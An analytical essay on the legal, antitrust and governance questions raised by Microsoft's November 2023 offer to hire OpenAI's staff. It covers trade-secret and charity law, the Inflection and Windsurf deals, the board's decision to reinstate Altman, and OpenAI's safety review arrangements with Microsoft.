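OpenAI could bring a claim only if its board was willing to sue. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors, so they could have instructed lawyers. But they would have been suing Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's computers, and would have had few employees left to help collect evidence.

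### What employees could take with them

Because California's Business and Professions Code voids non-compete clauses, an engineer could have resigned from OpenAI and started the same job at Microsoft the next day. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had made departing staff sign lifetime promises not to disparage it, but such a promise would not have kept anyone from working for Microsoft.

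Trade-secret law was a more serious obstacle. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. OpenAI's unpublished training methods and filtered data would almost certainly have qualified. To win, OpenAI would have had to show that particular people took, disclosed or used particular secrets without permission. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if the owner would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair.

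Such an order would have restricted which files the staff could use and what tasks they could do, much more than whether Microsoft could hire them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act bars judges from keeping people out of a job merely because of what they know. California's courts also reject the argument that someone who knows a secret will inevitably use it. In February 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber over files that an engineer had downloaded before he left Waymo. About eleven weeks later, a judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep the engineer from working on its laser sensors, but let its self-driving programme continue.

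Microsoft also had a defence that Uber lacked, because it held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. A judge would have had to decide whether that confidential contract covered each disputed piece of code. In the meantime, the judge could have ordered Microsoft to keep the training code and data from the new team, though this would not have sent anyone back to OpenAI. The researchers would then have had to rebuild the code and data from general knowledge, with lawyers checking that they weren't copying. That would have made a six-month delay, the longer end of Patel and Nishball's estimate, more likely than the shorter end.

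### Recruiting an entire company

OpenAI could also have accused Microsoft of interfering with its employment contracts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, listed the elements of such a claim in her ruling of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*. A plaintiff must prove that it had a valid contract with someone else, that the defendant knew about the contract and acted intentionally to cause a breach or disruption, and that the breach or disruption happened and caused damage.

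Several of these points would have been easy to prove. Microsoft knew that OpenAI employed these people, and Kevin Scott offered jobs to all of them in a post on X at 6:31 on Tuesday morning, according to the CMA, Britain's competition authority. But most American employees work "at will", so they can leave at any time without breaking a contract. The California Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004) that an employer who loses such staff must also show that the recruiter did something wrongful in itself, such as fraud or theft of secrets. Microsoft's public offer to match their pay would not have met that requirement.

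OpenAI might have had a better claim if Microsoft had promised in their partnership contracts not to recruit its staff. The terms the CMA published include no such promise, though one could be among the several restrictions it blacked out. California courts might not have enforced such a promise anyway.

Musk accused Microsoft of interference too, but with an agreement he said he had with OpenAI. This claim depended on his claim for breach of an implied contract, which he had dropped. His lawyers conceded the point at a hearing, and the judge dismissed the interference claim. Her decision therefore provides no guidance on whether Microsoft could lawfully have recruited OpenAI's staff.

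Officers and directors must also be loyal to their company while they serve. They may prepare to leave, but they may not secretly work for a competitor. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court held that the president of a legal publisher had broken this duty by secretly helping a competitor recruit his staff. The court also held the competitor liable.

Altman was no longer an officer after noon on Friday, and Brockman resigned within hours. Murati, Lightcap and Sutskever still held their posts when they signed the staff letter, and Sutskever was also a director. But they addressed the letter to the board and asked for an outcome other than a move to Microsoft, so it would be hard to describe as a secret plan to help Microsoft. Private help, such as sending Microsoft OpenAI's payroll, would have been riskier for an executive and given the board a much better case.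 Even then, OpenAI's remedy would most likely have been damages, won years later.

### What belonged to the charity

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue when someone diverts a charity's assets, but in November 2023 they would have had trouble identifying the asset that Microsoft was taking. A charity does not own its employees. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all the employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property there, according to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling. The nonprofit's main assets in 2023 were its control of that business and its claim on future profits. A mass departure could have made both nearly worthless without giving either to Microsoft.

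The attorneys general would have had more to object to if the directors had cooperated. If the board had sold Microsoft the training code, the data and ChatGPT, it would have been disposing of property held for a charitable purpose, so it would have needed a fair price and would have had to use the money for the mission. The attorneys general could have asked a judge to block a sale below fair value before it closed. They would also have wanted time to value the assets. In 2025 the two offices spent months negotiating terms for OpenAI's restructuring, without the threat of staff resignations that the board faced in November 2023.

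A donor might have sued as well. Under the traditional rule, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the California Supreme Court extended that right to trustees and others with a special interest, and in 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied these precedents to Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million. OpenAI objected that he had given the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own what donors pay into them. She ruled that this did not bar him from suing.

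Her decision helps donors now, but such a ruling would have been much less certain in 2023. Anyone who sued that November would first have had to argue that they had the right to sue.

### The claim against Microsoft

The January 2026 ruling was on summary judgment, the stage at which a judge removes claims too weak for trial. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*, Musk could take four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman to trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. He could also still argue that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty.

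Musk had to prove both knowledge of a breach and substantial help, but Microsoft contested only the knowledge. The judge pointed to three groups of evidence from which a jury could infer it:

- In early 2018, Scott wrote that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open project so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing".
- In notes of a meeting in October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting to get "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", presumably referring to OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI.
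- Microsoft knew about OpenAI's mission and about Musk's donations. It also knew that one aim of a restructuring proposed in 2022 was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

Microsoft argued that OpenAI had promised in each contract that the deal violated no obligation to anyone else, and that no witness had testified to telling Microsoft about any duty to Musk. Because the judge had to read the evidence at this stage in the light most favourable to Musk, she decided only that a jury could find that Microsoft knew.

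This evidence concerns Microsoft's investments, so even a verdict for Musk would not have established that offering jobs to the charity's employees was unlawful. None of the evidence dates from November 2023.

The jury did not decide that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members agreed on this unanimously on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

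Musk had three years to bring the fraud claim from the day he discovered the alleged fraud, or should have discovered it. He sued in August 2024, so the claim was too late if that day came before August 2021. Musk said he learned the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. OpenAI pointed to papers about its for-profit arm that Altman had sent him in 2018 and 2019. The judge left this dispute to the jury, which sided with OpenAI.

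The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said he would appeal. The trial covered only part of the case, because the judge had put Musk and xAI's competition claims, including one under federal merger law, into a second phase.

Musk's case against OpenAI took 21 months from filing to verdict. He had sought a faster ruling in November 2024 by asking for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. More than two months later, the judge said his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. In November 2023, Microsoft could have hired hundreds of people while a court considered a similar motion.

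### Whether hiring people counts as a merger

In the United States, companies must notify the government before completing a merger above a certain size, which was $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). They must then wait, usually for 30 days. The rules apply to purchases of shares or assets, and companies have generally not treated hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence as either. Microsoft already had its licence and planned to buy no shares, so it could probably have hired OpenAI's staff into its new subsidiary without notifying the government.

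The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, can still investigate a deal that nobody reported to the government. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in January 2026 that this includes deals in which a company hires all of a start-up's employees. But the agency would have had to persuade a judge that Microsoft's hiring of OpenAI's staff was an acquisition and was likely to harm competition. That argument would have been new in 2023 and would have taken months to prepare.

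British law turned out to be clearer. The CMA can review a transaction if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the companies are large enough in Britain. An enterprise is a set of business activities and need not be a company. The CMA explained how this applies to hiring in its decision on a deal Microsoft made four months after the OpenAI crisis.

### Microsoft and Inflection

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and several colleagues from his start-up, Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. The hires made up almost all of Inflection's staff, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist.

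This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts the price at $650 million, which the companies described as a licensing fee. The CMA blacked out the sums and the exact number of people, but it set out the parts of the deal:

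1. **Job offers.** Microsoft made them individually, and they did not depend on how many people accepted.
2. **A licence.** Microsoft could use Inflection's existing technology, but so could anyone else to whom Inflection chose to license it.
3. **A waiver.** Microsoft paid for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the recruiting.
4. **Credit.** Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on its use.
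5. **Technical help.** Some of the people who moved to Microsoft would support their old company for a transition period.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had taken the Inflection licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of litigation. Microsoft therefore thought it was worth paying to remove that risk even when the start-up was friendly. OpenAI's board had offered neither a new licence nor a waiver, so Microsoft RAI Inc. would have started work exposed to the kind of claims that Microsoft later paid Inflection to give up.

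Inflection kept its technology, its brand and Pi. Microsoft did not want Pi's users or trademark because it already had Copilot. A new chief executive, Sean White, took over at Inflection on the day of the announcement. The company turned to selling AI to businesses, but it needed its former staff to help keep the technology working. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send Pi, to ease the strain on its processors. It also let them export their conversations.

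Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise. It said that the employees had each chosen to resign, that recruiting them was normal in a labour market, and that Inflection still controlled its products and technology. The CMA disagreed, because Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring the same number of people separately. The team arrived with shared methods, priorities and plans, and carried on developing AI for consumers. The CMA found that the core team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to count as an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced this conclusion.

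The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, more than five months after the announcement and 50 days after it formally opened its investigation. Inflection's Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use, and competitors did not see the company as much of a threat.

The same reasoning would very probably have covered Microsoft's absorption of OpenAI's staff. Hundreds of people continuing their work in a Microsoft subsidiary would have had far more economic continuity than the Inflection team. The competition question would also have been much harder, because OpenAI was the leading developer. Ben Thompson was too confident in claiming "zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit", but he was right that there was little immediate risk, since no regulator was likely to reach a decision before the staff had settled in at Microsoft.

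The CMA can order companies to run their businesses separately while it investigates. Such an order might have separated the new subsidiary from the rest of Microsoft within weeks. That would have been inconvenient, but Nadella had already promised the team independence.

### What regulators concluded about Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking at the partnership on 8 December 2023, 17 days after the settlement, to find out whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI through its part in Altman's return. British law recognises three levels of control: legal control, the ability to determine a company's policy ("de facto control"), and the ability to materially influence that policy. A move from a lower level to a higher one can count as a merger.

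Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review that. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that required negotiating with Microsoft, so neither account was disinterested.

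On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It said that in November 2023 Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. Microsoft had minimal direct contact with the directors, and its views on the new board, which reached them through Altman, were not decisive.

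The CMA examined whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI after Altman's return, so its decision does not clear the absorption, which would have given Microsoft direct control of the staff. It assessed Microsoft's control as it stood in early 2025 and gave particular weight to changes made since 2023 that let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere. It also wrote that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

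The CMA's review took 15 months. *Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the reason for the length was not entirely clear when the CMA first announced the result. The full decision showed that the regulator had read large volumes of internal documents while the companies kept changing their terms. The formal merger inquiry lasted one day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, because almost all the work came before it.

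In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They found that the cloud companies had gained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity to varying degrees. They also warned that such partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing power and engineering talent, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

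In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from part of that report as a commissioner and was now chair of the FTC, said the agency was beginning to examine licence-and-hire deals to see whether companies were using them to avoid merger review. The following month senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let companies escape the usual reviews, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). As of January 2026, regulators had not unwound any of the deals. It is not obvious how they could, because an order can cancel a licence but can't make an engineer return to a former employer.

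### Google and Windsurf

In July 2025, Google paid to license the technology of Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers, and hired its chief executive and some of its employees without taking a stake, as Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* describes. The deal, reportedly worth $2.4 billion, became public on Friday 11 July. On Monday 14 July, Cognition, another AI coding company, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and remaining staff.

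| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Inflection, March 2024 | Windsurf, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $25 billion (Microsoft's estimate) | $650 million | $2.4 billion |
| Staff | All 770 invited | Almost all hired | Chief executive and some others hired |
| Company's consent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | An existing one, with gaps | A new one | A new one |
| Charity in control | Yes | No | No |
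| Left behind | ChatGPT and a company with few staff | Pi and a new business for corporate customers | A working product and most of the staff, soon sold |

These deals make Microsoft's timetable for OpenAI look more plausible than it did in 2023. A large company can move a start-up's core team in days, and regulators have so far examined such moves afterwards. But Microsoft's estimated cost for OpenAI was about 38 times what it paid for Inflection and ten times what Google paid for Windsurf. A deal of that size, for the leading company in the field, would have drawn regulators' attention much sooner.

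A company's consent probably mattered more than its size. Inflection and Windsurf both signed licences, so the people who left could start work without waiting for a court to decide what they were allowed to use. OpenAI's directors could have signed a similar licence over a weekend, which would have removed most of the risk of a trade-secrets lawsuit. But they controlled a charity, so they would then have had to convince two attorneys general that Microsoft had paid a fair price.

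## How the offer changed the board's decision

OpenAI's directors could not count on a court to stop employees from leaving. On 20 November 2023, they had to judge how likely the staff were to leave and whether losing them would harm OpenAI's mission more than taking Altman back. Microsoft could influence both judgments by offering the staff jobs, even if it never hired any of them.

### What each side had if the talks failed

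The table compares each side's outside option before and after Nadella's announcement on Sunday night.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | A new chief executive, with some staff resigning one by one | A new chief executive, with a real chance that most of the staff would leave together |
| Employees | Work under Shear, or look for another job alone | Work under Shear, or join Microsoft with their colleagues |
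| Altman and Brockman | Start a company without OpenAI's models or enough computers | Run a laboratory at Microsoft, which had a licence to the models and owned the computers |
| Microsoft | Keep its licence, but perhaps lose the researchers to competitors | Keep its licence and hire many of the researchers, for about $25 billion |

Altman's position improved a day before the announcement, when Nadella sent him the plan for Microsoft RAI Inc. on Saturday evening. He therefore negotiated on Sunday knowing that Microsoft was ready to hire him. The directors may not have known this until Nadella posted on X, in which case the offer put no pressure on them before then.

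The directors also had to believe that Microsoft would keep its promise. Hiring OpenAI's staff would be expensive, and Nadella plainly hoped to avoid it. In his deposition he described the hiring as a choice made "in a world of bad choices", according to GeekWire. But he thought losing the researchers to Google or Amazon would be worse, so Microsoft had good reason to go through with the plan if the talks failed.

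### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves OpenAI's mission:

- A new chief executive runs OpenAI and the staff stay: 100.
- Altman returns: 60.
- A new chief executive runs OpenAI and the staff leave: 10.

Let p be the probability of a mass departure if the board refuses to reinstate Altman. Refusing is then worth 100 × (1 − p) + 10 × p, or 100 − 90p. Reinstating him is worth 60 for certain. The board does better by reinstating him when 100 − 90p is less than 60, which means p is above about 44%.

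If the directors put the risk at 30% on Sunday afternoon, refusing is worth 73 and they appoint Shear. If Microsoft's offer and the staff letter then raise their estimate to 60%, refusing is worth 46 and they take Altman back. Nobody has moved to Microsoft in either case. A rise from 5% to 35% would have been just as large, but it would not have changed the decision because the estimate would have stayed below the threshold.

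The offer could also have lowered the threshold. A director who worried mostly about companies building AGI too fast might not mind much if OpenAI's researchers scattered among several employers, because their work would slow down. She might score that outcome at 50 instead of 10, and would then hold out until the risk of a mass departure passed 80%. But if the researchers all went to Microsoft, the same team would continue the same work and no charity would control it. She might well score that at 10, which would bring her threshold down to 44%. If she put the risk at 60% throughout, she would have refused before Microsoft's offer and given in after it.

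The value of reinstatement was also negotiable. The staff wanted every director to resign, but the settlement kept D'Angelo on the board, left Altman off it and provided for an investigation into the firing. If the directors had scored the staff's original terms at 40, they would have held out until the risk passed 67%. Better terms may partly explain why they refused on Monday, when nearly all the staff had already signed the letter, but agreed on Tuesday.

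### Letting the company fail

A director will never give in, however likely a mass departure becomes, if they think OpenAI without its staff serves the mission at least as well as OpenAI under Altman. In their letter, the staff attributed something close to this view to the board, and Sutskever later said it came from Helen Toner.

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer on 1 October 2025. He recalled a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but said his own answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

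Toner's view had some basis in OpenAI's principles. Its 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first and to help that rival instead, so the nonprofit does not treat its own survival as the goal. Still, Toner does not seem to have wanted OpenAI to collapse. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board had fired Altman to strengthen the company, and that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

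Her remark would have been useful in the negotiations, whether or not she intended it to be. Employees who threaten to destroy a company have less leverage over a director who says she could accept its destruction. Microsoft's offer weakened that position because OpenAI's work could now continue inside a much larger company even if OpenAI failed.

### How the directors explained the reversal

The directors seem to have expected little reaction when they fired Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". Toner told the court that the board had not asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. In the example's terms, the directors started with a low estimate of p and had to revise it within a weekend.

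Sutskever was the first to change sides, because he feared that the turmoil would ruin the company. "I didn't want it to be destroyed", he told the jury, a line that WIRED quotes in the headline of *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The headline also suggests that he had not changed his mind about the case against Altman, although on the Monday he had publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. His testimony is about the harm of keeping Altman out, not about whether Altman deserved to come back.

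Money is another possible explanation, because Sutskever had a very large stake in OpenAI. He said in his deposition that on the Saturday after the firing, he was not concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer did not let him say what he thought it was worth, so his claim is hard to test.

Microsoft's offer probably did not start Sutskever's change of mind, because he avoided the internet that weekend and did not know about it at first. It may have reached him indirectly, since the letter he signed on Monday named Microsoft as the place the staff would go. Even after he changed his mind, the three outside directors could still outvote him.

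For those three, the best evidence is Toner's testimony, reported by Luciano-Adams, that the offer "changed the calculus" on how to serve the mission. One reason she gave was that the staff's threat to leave had become more believable, which is the rise in p. Her mention of the mission would also fit the three placing a lower value on the company's failure, since the staff would be continuing their work at Microsoft. But she may have meant only that a mass departure had become more likely.

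She was speaking two and a half years later and had reason to show that outside pressure rather than second thoughts had changed the board's decision. But Microsoft's offer was only one of the pressures she described. In her December 2023 interview, she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman. The executive team was threatening to resign, and Murati was no longer willing to stay on as interim chief executive, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of a news story about the former directors' testimony.

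Murati testified that she feared OpenAI's researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's company, xAI. Rallying them around Microsoft and Salesforce became a key part of her plan to hold OpenAI together, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report based on one in Forbes. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff could reassure researchers who were considering Google, but it could also alarm directors who hoped those researchers would stay at OpenAI.

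The order of events suggests that Microsoft made a difference. On Sunday night the directors already faced resignations, angry executives and investors who wanted Altman back, and they appointed Shear anyway. They gave in two days later, after Nadella's announcement, the staff letter and better terms. The effects of the letter and the announcement are hard to separate, because the signatories relied on Microsoft's assurance of jobs. Without that assurance, employees might still have written a letter threatening to follow Altman to a start-up, but fewer directors would have believed that 770 people could do so. The offer probably helped persuade the board to give in, but it seems less likely that it would have been enough without the letter.

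Atkins reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The denial may well be true, but it makes little difference here, because Nadella had no board vote to back up a demand. Whatever he asked for, the directors had to respond to the fact that employees could now move to Microsoft.

### The proposed merger with Anthropic

That weekend the directors also looked for a better alternative of their own. They discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner told the court that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Lopatto reported.

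A merger with Anthropic might have replaced much of the leadership and expertise the board was about to lose. The directors had expected Murati to steady the company, but she no longer wanted the job. Amodei had once led research at OpenAI, and his staff at Anthropic knew how to train large models. If he and his staff could have kept OpenAI going, a mass departure would have done much less damage, and the directors could have held out longer.

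Sutskever gave the fullest account, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He heard about the proposal to merge with Anthropic from Toner on a board call, on Saturday or possibly Sunday. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited but also raised practical problems. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly". According to 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, he confirmed at trial that the talks had taken place and said he was "not excited" about a merger.

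Toner publicly disputed part of this, writing in a statement quoted by Marketing AI Institute that she was not the person who made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' views. The institute's article presents Sutskever as identifying Toner as the source of the proposal, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

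Sutskever and Toner disagree about how much support the merger had. Sutskever was not a neutral witness about Toner. She had published an article in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had also, at least at one point, supported removing her from the board. Toner's phrase "worth considering" expresses much less than enthusiasm. Both accounts are consistent with the board taking the idea seriously enough to make a call but never coming close to a deal.

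Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger even if Anthropic had agreed. GeekWire reports that an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The limited partners decided these by majority vote, weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so no Major Decision could pass without it.

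Those voting rules date from four years before the crisis, and OpenAI had since replaced the partnership with limited liability companies. But Microsoft kept its approval rights, which the CMA found covered mergers. Wetter, the Microsoft executive, testified that they also covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Microsoft seems very unlikely to have approved this merger, since Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic and Nadella objected to individual directors just for having ties to those companies.

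Microsoft had no such right over the choice of chief executive. If Amodei had been willing, the directors could have appointed him without merging the companies, but he would have come without Anthropic's staff, who were much of the idea's appeal.

Sutskever did not know what Anthropic's practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute thinks they probably involved the two companies' agreements with investors. That is a reasonable guess, and Microsoft's approval rights would have been an obvious example, but the talks may have ended before anyone asked for Microsoft's approval.

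Major Decisions included a dissolution, so the directors also needed Microsoft's consent to formally close OpenAI's business. They could still have let it fail by refusing to take Altman back, which required no investor's vote, and after the Anthropic talks ended, holding out meant roughly that. If Sutskever has the days right, those talks, which had been the board's most promising alternative, ended at about the time Microsoft gave the staff a better option.

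### Microsoft and the new directors

By Tuesday, 21 November, Altman was discussing with Microsoft who should sit on the board when he returned. In the unredacted texts that GeekWire published in 2026, three Microsoft executives suggested names and commented on those suggested by others.

Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, who had run Disney's television group, and Leslie Kilgore, a former head of marketing at Netflix. Scott had the longest list:

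- Amy Rao, a co-chair of Human Rights Watch
- Emilie Choi, the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Julia Hartz, a co-founder of the ticketing company Eventbrite
- Ciporra Herman, a former finance executive at Facebook
- Maynard Webb, a former chief executive of the call-centre company LiveOps
- Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn

Scott also praised Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, suggested Bing Gordon, and jokingly offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do it himself. Nadella gave that message a thumbs down. This makes 13 names, consistent with the 13 or 14 suggestions The American Bazaar reported from the trial.

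The next table shows what happened to the people who matter most to the dispute about Microsoft's influence.

| Candidate | Who raised the name | Microsoft's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Apparently Altman | Nadella and Scott opposed her | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon | Scott | Nadella opposed him | Did not join |
| Larry Summers | Already in Altman's plan | Smith thought him too risky | Joined in November 2023 |
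| Bret Taylor | The staff letter, then Altman | No reported objection | Joined in November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Already a director | No reported objection | Stayed |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Nadella | In favour | Joined in March 2024 |

Greene's case is the best evidence that Microsoft had an informal veto. Altman asked whether a candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No", and Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no". Gordon's case is much weaker evidence because Microsoft was withdrawing its own suggestion. Scott had proposed him before Nadella pointed out his connections to Amazon.

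Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. That fits Nadella's position, reported by GeekWire, that the board was free to ignore him. Summers's appointment also gives that position some support, since he joined even though Smith had warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". But Altman first asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with the arrangement, and Nadella asked to speak to Summers rather than refusing. The exchange looks more like Microsoft giving way than the board overruling it.

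Whether Microsoft had a veto therefore depends partly on who was deciding. Altman was unlikely to press for anyone Microsoft firmly opposed, because he needed its support whether he returned to OpenAI or not. The directors had more freedom and could have insisted on Greene, but there is no sign that they wanted her in particular, and they had many other candidates. Microsoft was also much better at keeping people off the board than at getting them onto it, as only one of its 13 candidates ever joined.

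Microsoft's job offer gave its opinions more weight than ordinary advice. The offer remained open while Altman and the directors discussed board candidates, so Altman could have rejected a board he disliked and taken much of the staff to Microsoft. Although the directors could ignore Microsoft's views on a candidate, they could not safely ignore Altman's, and he was consulting Microsoft as he negotiated.

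## What would have become of safety governance inside Microsoft

If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, many of the arrangements that let OpenAI delay or stop a dangerous model would not have moved with them. A charity's duty to its mission stays with the charity when its employees leave, and a contract binds only the companies that signed it.

Nobody has published a safety plan for Microsoft RAI Inc. Smith's message to Altman, which GeekWire found in the court files, covered registering and funding the company. The word "Responsible" in the subsidiary's name imposed no duty on it. Any account of how the new team would have handled safety is therefore an inference from the safety arrangements Microsoft and OpenAI had in place and how both had behaved before November 2023.

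### OpenAI's safeguards on 17 November 2023

OpenAI's legal structure gave the board its duty to the mission and its power to dismiss the chief executive. If the directors thought a model too dangerous to release, they could tell the chief executive to hold it back and fire him if he refused.

The charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to AGI, and to assist it, also belonged to the nonprofit. The charter leaves the details to each case but gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger. Dario Amodei had argued for this promise while he worked at OpenAI, and he made it his top safety demand when Microsoft first invested in 2019, according to notes that Tech Brew describes. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger made under the promise. The veto weakened the promise but did not cancel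 it, since OpenAI could probably still have stopped competing, or shared its research, without merging.

The profit cap was also part of the legal structure, but it could not stop a model from being developed or released. At most it reduced investors' potential gains from a system that was both extremely profitable and extremely risky, and Amy Hood had doubted that it had this effect.

The Deployment Safety Board rested on an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had set levels of capability that would trigger a review. Microsoft described the process in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* dates that document to 26 October 2023, about three weeks before the firing. When a model reached one of the agreed levels, staff recorded how they had looked for, measured and reduced its risks, sometimes with help from outside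 testers. The joint board examined this record before the model was first released or used in a product. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately. The companies had set up the process in 2021 and had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

OpenAI's remaining safeguards were its safety staff and their budgets. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever told the court that the team was doing "the most important work for the long term", Piedmont Exedra reported.

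In October 2023 OpenAI added the Preparedness team, under the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, to measure whether new models could help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. The team was less than a month old when the board fired Altman. The policy meant to tie its measurements to development decisions was still in progress, according to Microsoft's document. Both teams could warn OpenAI's management but had no legal right to make it listen.

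### How the Deployment Safety Board had worked

Microsoft reportedly bypassed the joint board in 2022 when it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a Madhyamam article relaying an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and the joint board had not approved it. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator Zvi cites what he takes to be a confirmation of the story. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

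The India test was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The article also reports testimony by Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought the precedent mattered. That seems right, because a review before release is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous, and skipping it is a lapse even if the model turns out to be safe.

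In winter 2022, Altman also wrongly told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The joint board seems to have been doing its job in that case, since it had not approved everything, but OpenAI's directors were relying on Altman to tell them the result.

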